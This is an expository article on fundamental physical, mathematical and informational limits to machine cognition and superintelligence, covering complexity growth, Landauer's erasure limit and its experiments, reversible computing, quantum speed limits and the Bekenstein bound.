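# Fundamental limits on machine cognition: physics, NP-hard problems and ignorance of the distant universe

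## What counts as a limit on a thinking machine

A limit on machine cognition is a bound on what a machine can compute, solve or know, however well it is designed. Some limits come from physics, because a computer is made of matter, uses energy and cannot send signals faster than light. Others come from mathematics, because no program can solve certain problems and no known program can quickly solve many more. Still others come from missing evidence, because a machine cannot infer a fact that left no trace within its reach. The subject goes back to the 1930s, when Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that mechanical reasoning has limits, and it now spans physics, computer science and philosophy.

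Much of the present interest in machine cognition concerns superintelligence, meaning a machine that reasons far better than the best humans in nearly every field. This is close to the definition by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom that Wikipedia quotes. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it excels in only one field. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a similar system in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and would run as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use the word for a still stronger reasoner, with as much computing power and memory as one likes, limited only by the laws of physics. This extreme version is convenient for studying limits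 because any limit on it also applies to weaker machines.

The limits bear on catastrophic risk because people draw opposite conclusions from them. Some writers infer that superintelligence is impossible, or that it would be harmless. The computer scientist Tim Dettmers, in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, argues against human-level general AI from "the physical reality of computation", and Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, uses the hardness of certain problems to counter the fear of an unstoppable machine. Others speak as though a superintelligence could do anything. Heninger and Johnson connect this habit with the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature and could therefore know the future as well as the past. Amodei rejects both views, arguing that even a "country of geniuses in a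 datacenter" could not remake the world in days, because it would have to wait for hardware and experiments, but that it is just as implausible that it would add little. People who underrate such a machine will not prepare for it, while those who overrate it may abandon defences that would have worked.

### Reasoning as a physical process

When a machine reasons, some piece of matter changes its state in an orderly way. The machine stores information as bits, each either 0 or 1. Anything with two distinguishable states can serve as a bit, such as a spot on a chip that either holds an electric charge or does not. An operation is one elementary step of a computation, such as changing one bit. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* lists three operations that are enough to build all the others. NOT turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0, AND takes two bits and returns 1 only if both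 are 1, and FANOUT copies a bit. On a digital computer, adding two numbers, choosing a chess move and drafting a letter are all long sequences of such operations. An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that determines which operation comes next.

Each step of a computation takes time, and quantum mechanics ties that time to the energy available, so a faster step needs more energy. Memory is also limited, because a given amount of matter with a given energy has only so many distinguishable states in which to store bits. Lloyd summarizes these two limits: "Energy limits speed. Entropy limits memory." (Entropy here measures the number of states the matter could be in.) A thinking machine also needs data, because an algorithm only transforms its input. Even a flawless forecasting program, for example, can't make a forecast without measurements.

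A mind has to calculate the consequences of what it knows. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) opens with a warning from Turing, who thought philosophers and mathematicians especially prone to assume that a mind learns all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns the fact. But a person can know the rules of chess perfectly and have no idea whether White can force a win, even though the rules already determine the answer.

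### How the cost grows

The time that calculation takes depends on the size of the problem, and computer scientists care more about how fast the running time grows with size than about how long any single case takes. They measure the size of the input by n, which might be the number of digits in an integer, cities on a salesman's route or symbols in a formula. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n^2 or n^3. It runs in exponential time if each additional unit of input multiplies the running time by a constant factor, such as 2 for a running time of 2^n.

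| n | n^3 | 2^n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| 50 | 125,000 | about 1.13 × 10^15 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | about 1.27 × 10^30 |

At n = 10, the n^3 and 2^n computations take almost the same number of operations. At n = 50, a machine that performs a billion operations a second finishes the n^3 computation in about an eighth of a millisecond and the 2^n computation in thirteen days. At n = 100, the same machine needs one millisecond for the first and some 40 trillion years for the second, roughly three thousand times the present age of the universe. Better hardware does not close the gap. In the same amount of time, a machine a thousand times as fast can handle inputs ten times as long in the n^3 case, but only about ten units longer in the 2^n case.

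Aaronson treats gaps this wide as differences of kind, like the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. The distinction hardly ever depends on how an engineer encodes the input or arranges the memory, though quantum computers can solve some problems in polynomial time that have no known polynomial-time method on ordinary machines. It also applies to problems as well as programs. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* recounts Alan Cobham's 1965 argument that the difficulty of computing a function is a property of the function itself, just as being impossible to compute is a property of some other functions.

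The distinction between polynomial and exponential algorithms is only a rule of thumb for which ones are practical. Aaronson gives the counterexample of an algorithm that takes 1.00000001^n steps, which is exponential but, until the input reaches tens of trillions of units, far faster than one that takes n^10000 steps. Such cases are rare. Polynomial algorithms have been usable, and exponential ones unusable, often enough that the field equates "polynomial" with "efficient".

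### Resources, problems and information

Three kinds of limit can stop a machine from answering a question. A limit on resources determines how much the machine can compute with a given amount of matter, energy and time. A limit on problems determines which problems it can solve with that much computation. A limit on information determines what it has evidence for.

A machine may fail to answer a question because it lacks computation or because it lacks evidence. In chess, the rules determine whether White can force a win, so a player needs no further facts, but the search is far too large for any existing computer. When someone tosses a fair coin in a sealed room, the answer is a single bit and there is nothing to calculate, but a machine outside the room can only guess, however powerful it is. Amodei gives the example of particle physicists, who have plenty of ingenious theories but too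 little accelerator data to choose among them; a superintelligence might not do drastically better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* describes a similar problem in intelligence work, where a system may have plenty of data and still lack what it needs, because gathering intelligence on a closed country such as North Korea is hard.

One can usually identify a limit by what would relieve it. More or better hardware eases a limit on resources. A better algorithm eases a limit set by the difficulty of a problem, unless a proof rules one out. Only new observations can supply missing evidence, and for some questions no observation is possible.

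The limits also interact, because how much the physical limit on speed matters depends heavily on the problem. Lloyd calculates that one kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second if all its energy went into computing. On a task that needs 2^n operations, such a computer could reach n = 193 in a year. The ordinary machine of the previous section, at a billion operations a second, reaches n = 54 in the same time. A speedup of more than 10^41 times therefore raises n by only 139. On a task that needs n^3 operations, the same speedup raises n from about 316,000 to more than 10^19.

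Other classifications divide the limits differently. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023), a work on the search for life, separates physical noise, the properties of the hardware and the mathematics of computation, but omits missing evidence. *Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) pairs a mathematical limit with an informational one: no consistent formal system capable of arithmetic can prove every truth, and an observer with finitely precise measurements can forecast a chaotic system only so far ahead. It leaves out energy and speed. A full account needs physical, mathematical and informational limits, since a machine with ample hardware and an efficient algorithm may still lack the data it needs.

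### How surely a limit holds

Limits on thinking machines differ in how certain they are, though authors often list them as if they were equally certain. Some are theorems, some are physical laws, some are conjectures, and many are facts about how people currently build computers.

A theorem is as certain as its proof, but it applies only to what it states. Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually halt. Faster chips, quantum hardware or greater intelligence would not change this. The proof does not rule out answering the question for particular programs. Markov (2014) remarks in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* that software developers do this whenever they review each other's code, and that teachers do it when they grade programming exams.

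Physical laws rest on experiment. In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit must release a minimum amount of heat, and experimenters confirmed this in 2012. New physics could in principle overturn such a law, and Markov allows that discovering new particles might lift some of the bounds, but it would be rash to count on this.

Some limits are only conjectured. The best known is P ≠ NP, which means roughly that for some problems, a proposed solution can be checked quickly but no method can find one quickly. No one has proved it, but most experts believe it, and decades of failed attempts to find fast methods support it. Markov describes the general reliance on it as a kind of faith, and notes that the computer scientist Donald Knuth does not share that faith. Knuth argues that P = NP would contradict nothing now known.

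Engineering limits are the least secure, and people tend to mistake them for laws of nature. The diffraction limit, for example, governs how small a spot a lens can make with light of a given wavelength. With the 193-nanometre lasers that chipmakers were using and the best available optics, it seemed to rule out features smaller than about 69 nanometres. Chipmakers went on to use the same lasers for the 45-nanometre generation of chips and then the 22-nanometre one, by altering the lighting and distorting the stencil in advance so that the blurred image came out in the right shape. Diffraction still applied, but the inference from it to the smallest printable transistor failed because it relied on an unstated assumption about stencils.

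Dettmers's case against human-level AI raises the same difficulty. In *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026), an episode of The MAD Podcast with Matt Turck, Dettmers argues that moving data between memory and processor constrains progress, and the computer scientist Dan Fu replies that current systems leave a great deal of performance unused. Moving data certainly takes time and energy, but engineers would have to determine how much of today's use is due to physics and how much to chip design. An argument that no machine could ever reach human level holds only if nearly all of it is due to physics.

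### When a bound is a ceiling

A bound is any level that performance cannot exceed. For superintelligence, a bound counts as a ceiling only if it is low enough to keep a machine from doing something people care about, so even a limit we are certain of may not matter.

Lloyd's limit on how fast a kilogram of matter can compute has no practical relevance for most purposes. A human brain has on the order of 10^14 synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If each performs a thousand operations a second, a crude but probably generous estimate, the brain performs 10^17 operations a second. Lloyd's limit is more than 10^33 times higher, so it would remain irrelevant even if the estimate for the brain were wrong by a factor of a billion. Markov calls bounds of this type too loose to obstruct practical computers. He reports that they would allow Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing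 power, to continue for 150 years by Lloyd's estimate and 600 by another, while the chip industry in 2014 expected ten or twenty. Yampolskiy's *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* uses ultimate physical limits as an argument against endlessly self-improving software, but acknowledges in the same passage that computers are obviously far from running out of matter.

For other tasks, the limit is only slightly above human performance. Heninger and Johnson call the distance between the two "headroom" and give two reasons why there might be little of it. A task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly. No intelligence can beat a careful child at tic-tac-toe, for example. Other tasks may be so hard that nobody can do them well, such as predicting the weather on a particular day next year, where a superintelligence would do little better than a human forecaster.

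Other bounds apply to both humans and machines but still leave a wide gap between them. Aaronson stresses that when complexity theorists call a problem intractable, they mean that it appears to be at least as hard for people as for computers. People and computers may still perform differently on it, because growth rates describe how the work increases with input size, not how fast anyone does it. Gwern makes this point in *Complexity no Bar to AI* against those who expect a common bound to make humans and machines equal. If two reasoners face the same 2^n problem and one is a billion times faster, the faster one can handle inputs about thirty units larger in the same time. Whether that lead is trivial or decisive depends on what the problem is for.

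The height of a limit has to be judged separately for each skill, relative to current human ability. According to AI Impacts, a research group, a superintelligence would put humans at a serious disadvantage if they are far below the ceiling on many important skills, but not at much of a disadvantage if they are already near it, perhaps with the help of narrower AI tools. Some limits, such as the speed of light, are fixed, but others can change over time. Amodei expects that many obstacles that are severe at first, such as a shortage of data or slow experiments, will become less restrictive as human or artificial researchers invent instruments and methods to get around them.

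## The energy cost of erasing information

The second law of thermodynamics states that the total entropy of a closed system does not fall on average. Landauer, a physicist at IBM, used this law to derive the minimum heat that erasing a bit releases. This minimum, called the Landauer limit, caps the number of bits that any machine can erase with a given supply of energy.

### From two states to one

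The derivation needs only a one-bit memory, which can be modelled as a particle in a landscape with two valleys separated by a hill. The left valley stands for 0 and the right valley for 1. The surroundings, at absolute temperature T, constantly jostle the particle, but the hill is high enough to keep it in its valley. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) gives the following argument.

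1. Before the erasure, the particle is equally likely to be in either valley. A system with W equally likely states has entropy k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and ln is the natural logarithm. The memory therefore has entropy k ln 2.
2. The erasure puts the particle in the left valley, wherever it started. Only one state remains, and k ln 1 is zero, so the memory has lost k ln 2 of entropy.
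3. The total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2.
4. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T. The erasure must therefore release at least kT ln 2 of heat.

At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, kT is 4.14 × 10^-21 joules and the Landauer limit is 2.87 × 10^-21 joules.

The argument applies whatever the memory is made of. The heat comes from merging two possible states into one, which ordinary logic operations often do. An AND gate, for example, outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so the input can't be recovered from a 0. A NOT gate merges no states and has no such minimum. The minimum heat is also lower when erasure is unreliable. If the particle ends in the correct valley with probability p, the minimum is kT [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]. This equals kT ln 2 when p is 1 and zero when p is one half,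 because the memory is then as random as it was before the erasure.

The result also mattered to physicists because of a nineteenth-century thought experiment. James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny demon that sorts fast molecules from slow ones, creating a temperature difference that can drive an engine, apparently without using energy. Charles Bennett, also of IBM, and Oliver Penrose independently pointed out that the demon has to record what it sees. Erasing that record takes at least as much energy as the engine produces. Most physicists accepted this, but *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer, 2014) reports persistent scepticism inside and outside physics, which made direct tests worthwhile.

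### Measuring the heat

The group around Bérut and Ciliberto in Lyon carried out the first test in 2012, using a two-micrometre silica bead suspended in water. A laser beam that jumped between two spots 10,000 times a second created two energy wells, and the bead stored one bit by sitting in one or the other. To erase the bit, the researchers lowered the barrier between the wells from more than 8 kT to about 2.2 kT, moved the water cell so that drag pushed the bead to one side, and raised the barrier again. No thermometer can register 10^-21 joules, so they calculated the heat from the bead's recorded path and the force on it, averaging over a few hundred repetitions.

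Slower erasures released less heat. Extrapolating the data to an infinitely slow erasure gave 0.72 kT, close to the predicted 0.693 kT. However, each point had an uncertainty of 0.15 kT, the procedure sometimes failed, and the averages covered only the runs that ended in the correct valley. One set of 40-second runs averaged 0.59 kT, which is below the limit for perfect erasure, but only about 80 percent of those runs succeeded, and the general formula gives a minimum of 0.19 kT at that success rate.

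Jun and colleagues removed most of these doubts. They photographed a 200-nanometre fluorescent particle every 10 milliseconds and used electric fields to push it as though it were in a landscape they chose. This let them keep the hill at 13 kT, high enough to prevent accidental crossings. Complete erasure took 0.71 ± 0.03 kT of work in the slow limit. In a control, they lowered and raised the hill in the same way but never tilted the landscape, so the particle ended in either valley at random and nothing was erased. The control took 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. Moving the particle therefore took almost no work, and erasure required work because it reduced two possible states to one.

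Dago, Pereda and colleagues made a still more precise measurement in *Information and thermodynamics* (2021), coming within about 1 percent of the Landauer limit. They used a microscopic silicon beam that vibrates in air, with an electronic feedback loop supplying the two valleys. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014) extended the tests to memory that resembles a practical storage device. *Single-atom demonstration of quantum Landauer principle* (2018) tested a single trapped ion and reports that the principle holds once its formula includes quantum terms. In all of these experiments, the limit applies to the average heat released over many runs. Single runs often release less than kT ln 2, when a chance jolt pushes the particle the right way.

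### The extra cost of erasing quickly

Erasing a bit with energy close to the limit takes time. A slow erasure lasting a time τ uses an average energy of roughly kT (ln 2 + B/τ), where B depends on the device. For the bead in water, B was about 8 seconds, so an erasure in 5 seconds used about 2.3 kT, more than three times the limit. The silicon beam responds far faster, and Dago and colleagues used it to erase a bit in about 100 milliseconds with only 10 percent more energy than the limit.

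The formula fails when the erasure is faster than the memory can settle. *Dynamics of information erasure and extension of Landauer's bound to fast processes* (2021) attributes the extra work mainly to drag in a heavily damped memory, such as a bead in water, and to the memory heating itself in a lightly damped one. In *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (2026), Barros, Whitelam and colleagues studied this fast regime with a vibrating beam that takes about two milliseconds to settle. When they erased faster than that, the heat had no time to escape. Squeezing the beam's motion into half the space then doubles its temperature, and the minimum work rises from 0.69 kT to 1 kT, before counting any extra work needed for speed. They used a neural network to search for the best sequence of pushes, and in this regime its solutions needed much less work than the standard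 procedure, with few failures. Nobody has proved that these solutions use the least work possible.

Electronic devices can be much faster. Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, stored a bit in the position of a vortex, a whirl of current in a superconducting film at 4.2 kelvin. They estimate that at 150,000 erasures a second, each erasure would dissipate about five times the Landauer limit at that temperature. The estimate comes from a simulation fitted to their measurements, because their apparatus could drive the vortex back and forth but could not measure a true erasure. Cooling the device also takes energy. Even a perfect refrigerator needs 70 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4.2 kelvin to a room at 300 kelvin, so the minimum energy per erasure, including refrigeration, is the same as at room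 temperature.

### Brains, chips and the Sun

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. At the Landauer limit and 300 kelvin, a computer using 20 watts could erase 7 × 10^21 bits a second. With the Sun's whole output, 3.8 × 10^26 watts, it could erase about 1.3 × 10^47 bits a second.

Comparing these figures with thinking requires an estimate of how much computation thinking takes. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated this for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, using four methods and consulting more than 30 experts. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, Carlsmith considers it more likely than not that 10^15 floating-point operations a second are enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does. A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers, so it involves many one-bit steps. If each operation erased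 a thousand bits, a machine at the Landauer limit would need about three milliwatts to match the brain at this rate.

Real chips use far more energy than the Landauer limit. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, as their benchmark. It performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which roughly matches Carlsmith's figure for the brain, but it draws 700 watts, 35 times the brain's power. Each operation uses as much energy as 240 million erasures at the Landauer limit. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling of efficiency about every 2.7 years. A 2026 chip on that trend would use a little under half as much energy per operation, still equivalent to more than 100 million erasures.

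| Step | Energy (joules) | Multiple of the Landauer limit at 300 K |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at the limit | 2.9 × 10^-21 | 1 |
| One transistor switch, estimated minimum | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 | 10 to 350 |
| One 16-bit operation, estimated best for conventional chips | 3.4 × 10^-15 | 1.2 million |
| One operation in a brain, if it performs 10^15 a second | 2 × 10^-14 | 7 million |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 6 × 10^-13 | 210 million |
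| One 16-bit operation on an H100 | 7 × 10^-13 | 240 million |

Engineering limits will stop conventional chips long before the Landauer limit does. A transistor whose two states differed in energy by only kT ln 2 would flip at random, and holding a bit reliably takes 10 to 100 times as much energy. A multiplication also switches many transistors, between 30 and 3,000 even for 4-bit numbers by Ho and colleagues' estimate.

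Wires use even more energy. Sending a signal along a wire requires charging it, which takes ½CV² of energy, where C is the wire's capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) and V is the voltage. One centimetre of wire on a chip has a capacitance of about 2 × 10^-12 farads, so charging it to 0.7 volts takes 5 × 10^-13 joules, or 170 million times the Landauer limit. Capacitance per centimetre has barely changed in 15 years. The voltage can be lowered, but leakage and unreliable switching make very low voltages impractical. From these constraints, Ho and colleagues expect conventional chips to improve about 200-fold on the H100, give or take a factor of roughly five.

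Even that ceiling would not prevent a machine from reaching human level. A chip 200 times as efficient as the H100 would perform 10^15 operations a second on about 3.5 watts, less than a fifth of what the brain uses. Energy would still limit how many such machines a power station could run.

### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies only to steps that merge states, so a reversible computer, which uses only steps that can be undone, can avoid it. Useful functions such as AND discard information, but a gate can avoid this by keeping its inputs. The Toffoli gate takes three bits and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends as the AND of the other two, which pass through unchanged. Applying the gate again restores the original bits. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli showed in 1982 how to build computers from reversible gates, using one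 that swaps two bits when a third is 1. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) notes that physics sets no minimum on the heat that reversible gates release.

A computer that keeps every input fills its memory with leftover data, and erasing that data would use the energy it had saved. Bennett solved this problem in 1973, and *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) summarizes his method. The computer runs forward, saving every intermediate result, and copies the answer into blank memory. It then runs the computation backwards, which returns the memory holding the intermediate results to its blank state. Only the input and the answer remain, and the only unavoidable energy use is in preparing the memory that holds them.

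Saving this energy takes extra memory and time. A computation of a trillion steps may need room for a trillion intermediate results. Bennett later showed how to keep only a few checkpoints, recomputing the stretches between them as needed and then undoing them. For a computation divided into 1,024 stretches, this method needs about 11 checkpoints at a time instead of 1,024, but it runs 59,049 stretches in total, which makes it about 58 times slower.

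Reversible machines also have to run slowly to save energy. *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) compares the loss from driving a computation forward to friction, and states that the entropy produced per gate operation is inversely proportional to the time the operation takes. A gate that runs at half speed wastes half as much per operation. As Quanta Magazine (2025) explains, this suits AI because much of its work can be divided among many processors. Twice as many chips at half the speed do the same work for about half the energy, though the extra chips cost money.

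Errors keep a reversible computer's energy use above zero. Heat and quantum effects occasionally flip a bit, and correcting it means erasing the record of the error, which takes energy. Sandberg and colleagues note that a machine can delay this erasure by moving the faulty bit into spare memory, but it must eventually clear that memory too. Running more slowly reduces friction but lets more errors accumulate during each step. If a step takes time t, it uses roughly a/t of energy to overcome friction and bt to correct errors, where a and b depend on the hardware. The total is lowest when t equals the square root of a/b, and better hardware can lower this minimum but not eliminate it.

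That minimum could still be tiny. If one operation in a trillion went wrong and each correction erased 100 bits, the machine would erase one bit for every ten billion operations. *Kinetic Inductors*' claim about gates also has some experimental support. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment that moved charge through a resistor without erasing any information and dissipated much less than kT ln 2.

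### Reversible hardware in 2025 and 2026

Engineers have been trying to build reversible computers for decades. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, recommended reversible logic in 1984, and about a dozen research programmes have since made test chips. Most of these chips use ordinary transistors with an unusual power supply. A conventional chip charges a wire and then dumps the charge, losing the energy as heat. A reversible chip raises and lowers the voltage gradually, so that most of the energy flows back to the supply. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents software for converting ordinary circuits into reversible ones, points out that the charge has no path back unless the circuit also undoes its computation. Discarding a bit in such hardware therefore dissipates the full energy of a switching operation, which is far above the Landauer limit.

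The best-known recent chip is Ice River, from the London start-up Vaire Computing. In an August 2025 test, it used around 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives a data frequency of 500 megahertz and an energy-recovery factor of 1.41 for the chip's adding circuit, which fits that saving. Vaire's Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe that the team had deliberately kept the logic simple and concentrated on the resonator, the circuit that stores and returns the energy. Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* describes the company's early chips as proofs of concept rather than commercial products.

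A saving of 30 percent is small compared with the factor of millions that physics allows. Size is one obstacle. *ZettaLith* (2025), a design study for a very large AI processor, rejected Vaire's approach because a resonator 34 micrometres across takes up too much chip area, and treated reversible logic as a long-term prospect. Superconducting circuits come closer to the Landauer limit, but they need constant refrigeration. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites a superconducting 8-bit adder that dissipated 24 kT per junction (its basic switching element), about 35 times the limit at its operating temperature.

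### Waiting for a colder universe

Because the Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, a machine in colder surroundings can erase more bits with the same energy. Space is filled with radiation left over from the Big Bang, now at about 3 kelvin, which cools as the universe expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will fall below 2.67 × 10^-30 kelvin, the temperature of the radiation that the accelerating expansion itself produces, and the surroundings will get no colder after that. One joule could then erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it can today. Sandberg and colleagues therefore argue that a civilisation that wanted to compute as much as possible should gather its resources early and lie dormant until the universe is cold. They suggest this as one explanation of why nobody has seen any aliens.

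The full gain may be out of reach, because they calculate that quantum tunnelling replaces heat as the main source of memory errors below about 10^-8 kelvin, a temperature the radiation will reach in some 270 billion years. They suggest that a civilisation might reasonably wake up then, when the gain would be a factor of about 300 million.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel reject the argument for waiting. In their view, a computer uses up order when it erases bits, and this is what should be counted instead of energy. A system's order is how far its entropy falls below the maximum possible for its energy. One bit of order is enough to erase one bit of data, whatever the temperature of space. Sandberg and colleagues assume that the entropy from erasures has to go into the background radiation, but today's universe has many other places to put it.

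Suppose a civilisation has one hot object and one cold one. An ideal engine running between them can power the erasure of information and deposit the resulting entropy in the colder object, until the two reach the same temperature. If S is their combined entropy at the start and S_max their combined entropy at the end, the engine can erase (S_max − S)/(k ln 2) bits. This number does not depend on the temperature of the background radiation, so the civilisation would gain nothing by delaying these erasures until the radiation cools.

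Waiting would help only after the civilisation had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up every temperature difference within it. Its only remaining resource would then be the difference between its own warm matter and the cooling sky. Using that difference continuously would allow almost no erasures, since the number allowed by each small drop in temperature is proportional to the square of the drop. Letting the difference grow and using it once would allow far more. Bennett and colleagues caution that their simple model treats the background radiation as an unlimited store for heat, and that a more realistic model might undermine both sides of the argument. In the simple model, though, the cooling of the universe gives a civilisation no reason to sleep now and an additional reason to take control of as much matter as possible.

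## Speed, memory and signal delay in any physical computer

A reversible computer can avoid the heat that Landauer's principle requires for erasing information, but it still needs energy to run quickly. Quantum mechanics limits how many operations a second a given amount of energy can support, even if none of that energy turns into heat. Physics also limits how many bits fit in a region of space, and the speed of light limits how quickly the parts of a large machine can coordinate.

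### Energy and speed

When a bit changes from 0 to 1, the matter storing it moves to an orthogonal quantum state, meaning one that a measurement can reliably tell apart from the old one. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that this move takes at least h/(4E), where h is Planck's constant (6.63 × 10^-34 joule-seconds) and E is the system's average energy above its minimum. If every operation requires such a move, a machine can perform at most 4E/h operations a second, or about 6 × 10^33 per joule.

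The proof is short. A quantum state is a blend of components, each with a definite energy E_n and a weight p_n, and the weights add up to 1. Each component oscillates at a frequency of E_n/h. After a time t, the state is orthogonal to the original only if the weighted sums of cos(2πE_n t/h) and of sin(2πE_n t/h) are both zero. For any x that is not negative, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Setting x to 2πE_n t/h and adding up the components gives:

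sum of cosines ≥ 1 − 4Et/h − (2/π) × (sum of sines)

Since both sums are zero, 4Et/h must be at least 1, so t must be at least h/4E.

A system reaches this limit if it is an equal superposition of its lowest-energy state and a state of energy 2E. It then alternates between two orthogonal states. For a long computation that passes through many states, Margolus and Levitin found a maximum rate of 2E/h, which is half as fast. Lloyd uses the higher figure because a simple gate such as NOT only moves a bit between two states. Parallel processing does not raise the total rate, because when N gates share the same energy, each runs N times more slowly.

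The theorem assumes an isolated system. It improved on an older result, which gave the minimum time as h/4ΔE, where ΔE is the spread of the system's energy around its average. The older result did not limit the speed of a machine with a fixed energy supply, because the spread can be arbitrarily large while the average stays the same.

Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in 1962, usually quoted as c²/h, or about 1.4 × 10^50 bits a second for each kilogram, where c is the speed of light. Bremermann's limit applies to how fast a system can process or transmit bits, while the Margolus–Levitin theorem limits how fast its state can change. Bremermann relied on the uncertainty relation between energy and time, and *Quantum speed limits* (2017), a review of the field, reports that physicists have largely disputed this use of it. The later theorem gave the idea a firm basis without changing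 the number much. For energy E = mc², 4E/h is exactly four times Bremermann's figure.

### Space and memory

In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed a limit on the information in a region of space. If a sphere of radius R contains total energy E, including the energy of its mass, the number of bits I inside it satisfies

I ≤ 2πER/(ħc ln 2)

where ħ is h divided by 2π. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, works this out as 2.6 × 10^43 bits per kilogram for each metre of radius. A proton could hold at most 44 bits and a hydrogen atom about four million. A one-kilogram sphere with a volume of one litre could hold 1.6 × 10^42.

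Bekenstein wanted to protect the second law of thermodynamics. A black hole's entropy depends on its size. If a small, light object could carry unlimited entropy, dropping it into a black hole would destroy more entropy than the hole gained. The argument is persuasive, but it doesn't precisely define the terms of the formula. In quantum field theory, even empty space has correlations across any boundary, so the ordinary entropy of a region is infinite. *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018) discusses several definitions of energy and entropy, and the bound fails under some of them.

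Horacio Casini proved a version of the Bekenstein bound in *Relative entropy and the Bekenstein bound* (2008). Casini subtracted the entropy of empty space from that of the region, then did the same with an energy term. The second result minus the first is the relative entropy, which measures how well an observer confined to the region could distinguish its contents from empty space. Relative entropy is never negative, so the entropy can't exceed the energy term. *Black hole entropy and the Bekenstein bound* (2018) calls this a one-line proof. Casini's version also answers an old objection that more kinds of particle would allow more entropy for the same energy. Casini showed that the entropy levels off as the number of kinds grows.

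The proof is limited because the energy term has Bekenstein's simple form, R times E, only for special regions. Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, therefore call the general reading of the bound as a limit on information "folklore rather than established fact". They tested it on a sender with access to all of space and an accelerating receiver, who sees only part of space and encounters thermal noise. The bound held for ordinary bits and quantum bits but not for "zero-bits", a weaker quantum resource that lets a receiver check a message against a chosen state but not read it. When they also restricted the region and energy available to the sender, the bound held for zero-bits too. A computer that writes and reads its own memory inside a box is closer to this second case.

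Physicists are still working on the exact statement of Bekenstein's limit. *Bounding relative entropy for non-unitary excitations in quantum field theory* (2026) cites a newer proof, by Roberto Longo, that relative entropy stays below 2πRE (in units where ħ and c equal 1). *Relative entropy for $\lambda \phi^4$ in the Rindler wedge* (2026) derives the same inequality for a field whose particles interact, a more realistic case than the free fields of most earlier examples. These results don't affect computer design, because matter runs out of usable states long before it reaches the limit.

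### A one-kilogram computer

Lloyd calculated the physical limits on a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Its energy is mc², or 9 × 10^16 joules, and 4E/h then gives the 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second mentioned earlier. To find the memory limit, Lloyd calculated the maximum entropy of that much energy in a litre. An exact answer would require a complete theory of particles and gravity, so Lloyd assumed that all the energy had become light trapped in the box. The light would have a temperature of 590 million kelvin and enough distinguishable states to store 2 × 10^31 bits. This result depends only weakly on the assumption of light, since 10,000 times as many kinds of particle would raise it only tenfold. The memory is about 75 billion times smaller than the Bekenstein bound for a sphere of the same volume and energy.

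Such a computer would be a fireball, because it reaches its top speed only if all its mass has turned into energy, about as much as a 21-megaton bomb releases. The radiation would push outwards with roughly a thousand times the pressure at the centre of the Sun. No known material could contain it, and it would otherwise escape in less than a nanosecond. The calculation also assumes complete control over every particle.

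Errors limit the computer further, because it has to expel the entropy they create and can do so only through its surface. Lloyd calculates that the machine would overheat if more than about one operation in ten billion went wrong. Even at that error rate, 4 × 10^26 watts would have to flow through it, slightly more than the Sun's total output. He concludes that a real machine would have to run well below the maximum speed.

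### What ordinary matter allows

Solid matter can store much less. A kilogram contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei, and each could in principle store one bit, as single atoms and nuclei already do in some quantum computers. Sandberg cites a more conservative molecular design that needs about ten atoms per bit and would store 5 × 10^24 bits in a litre.

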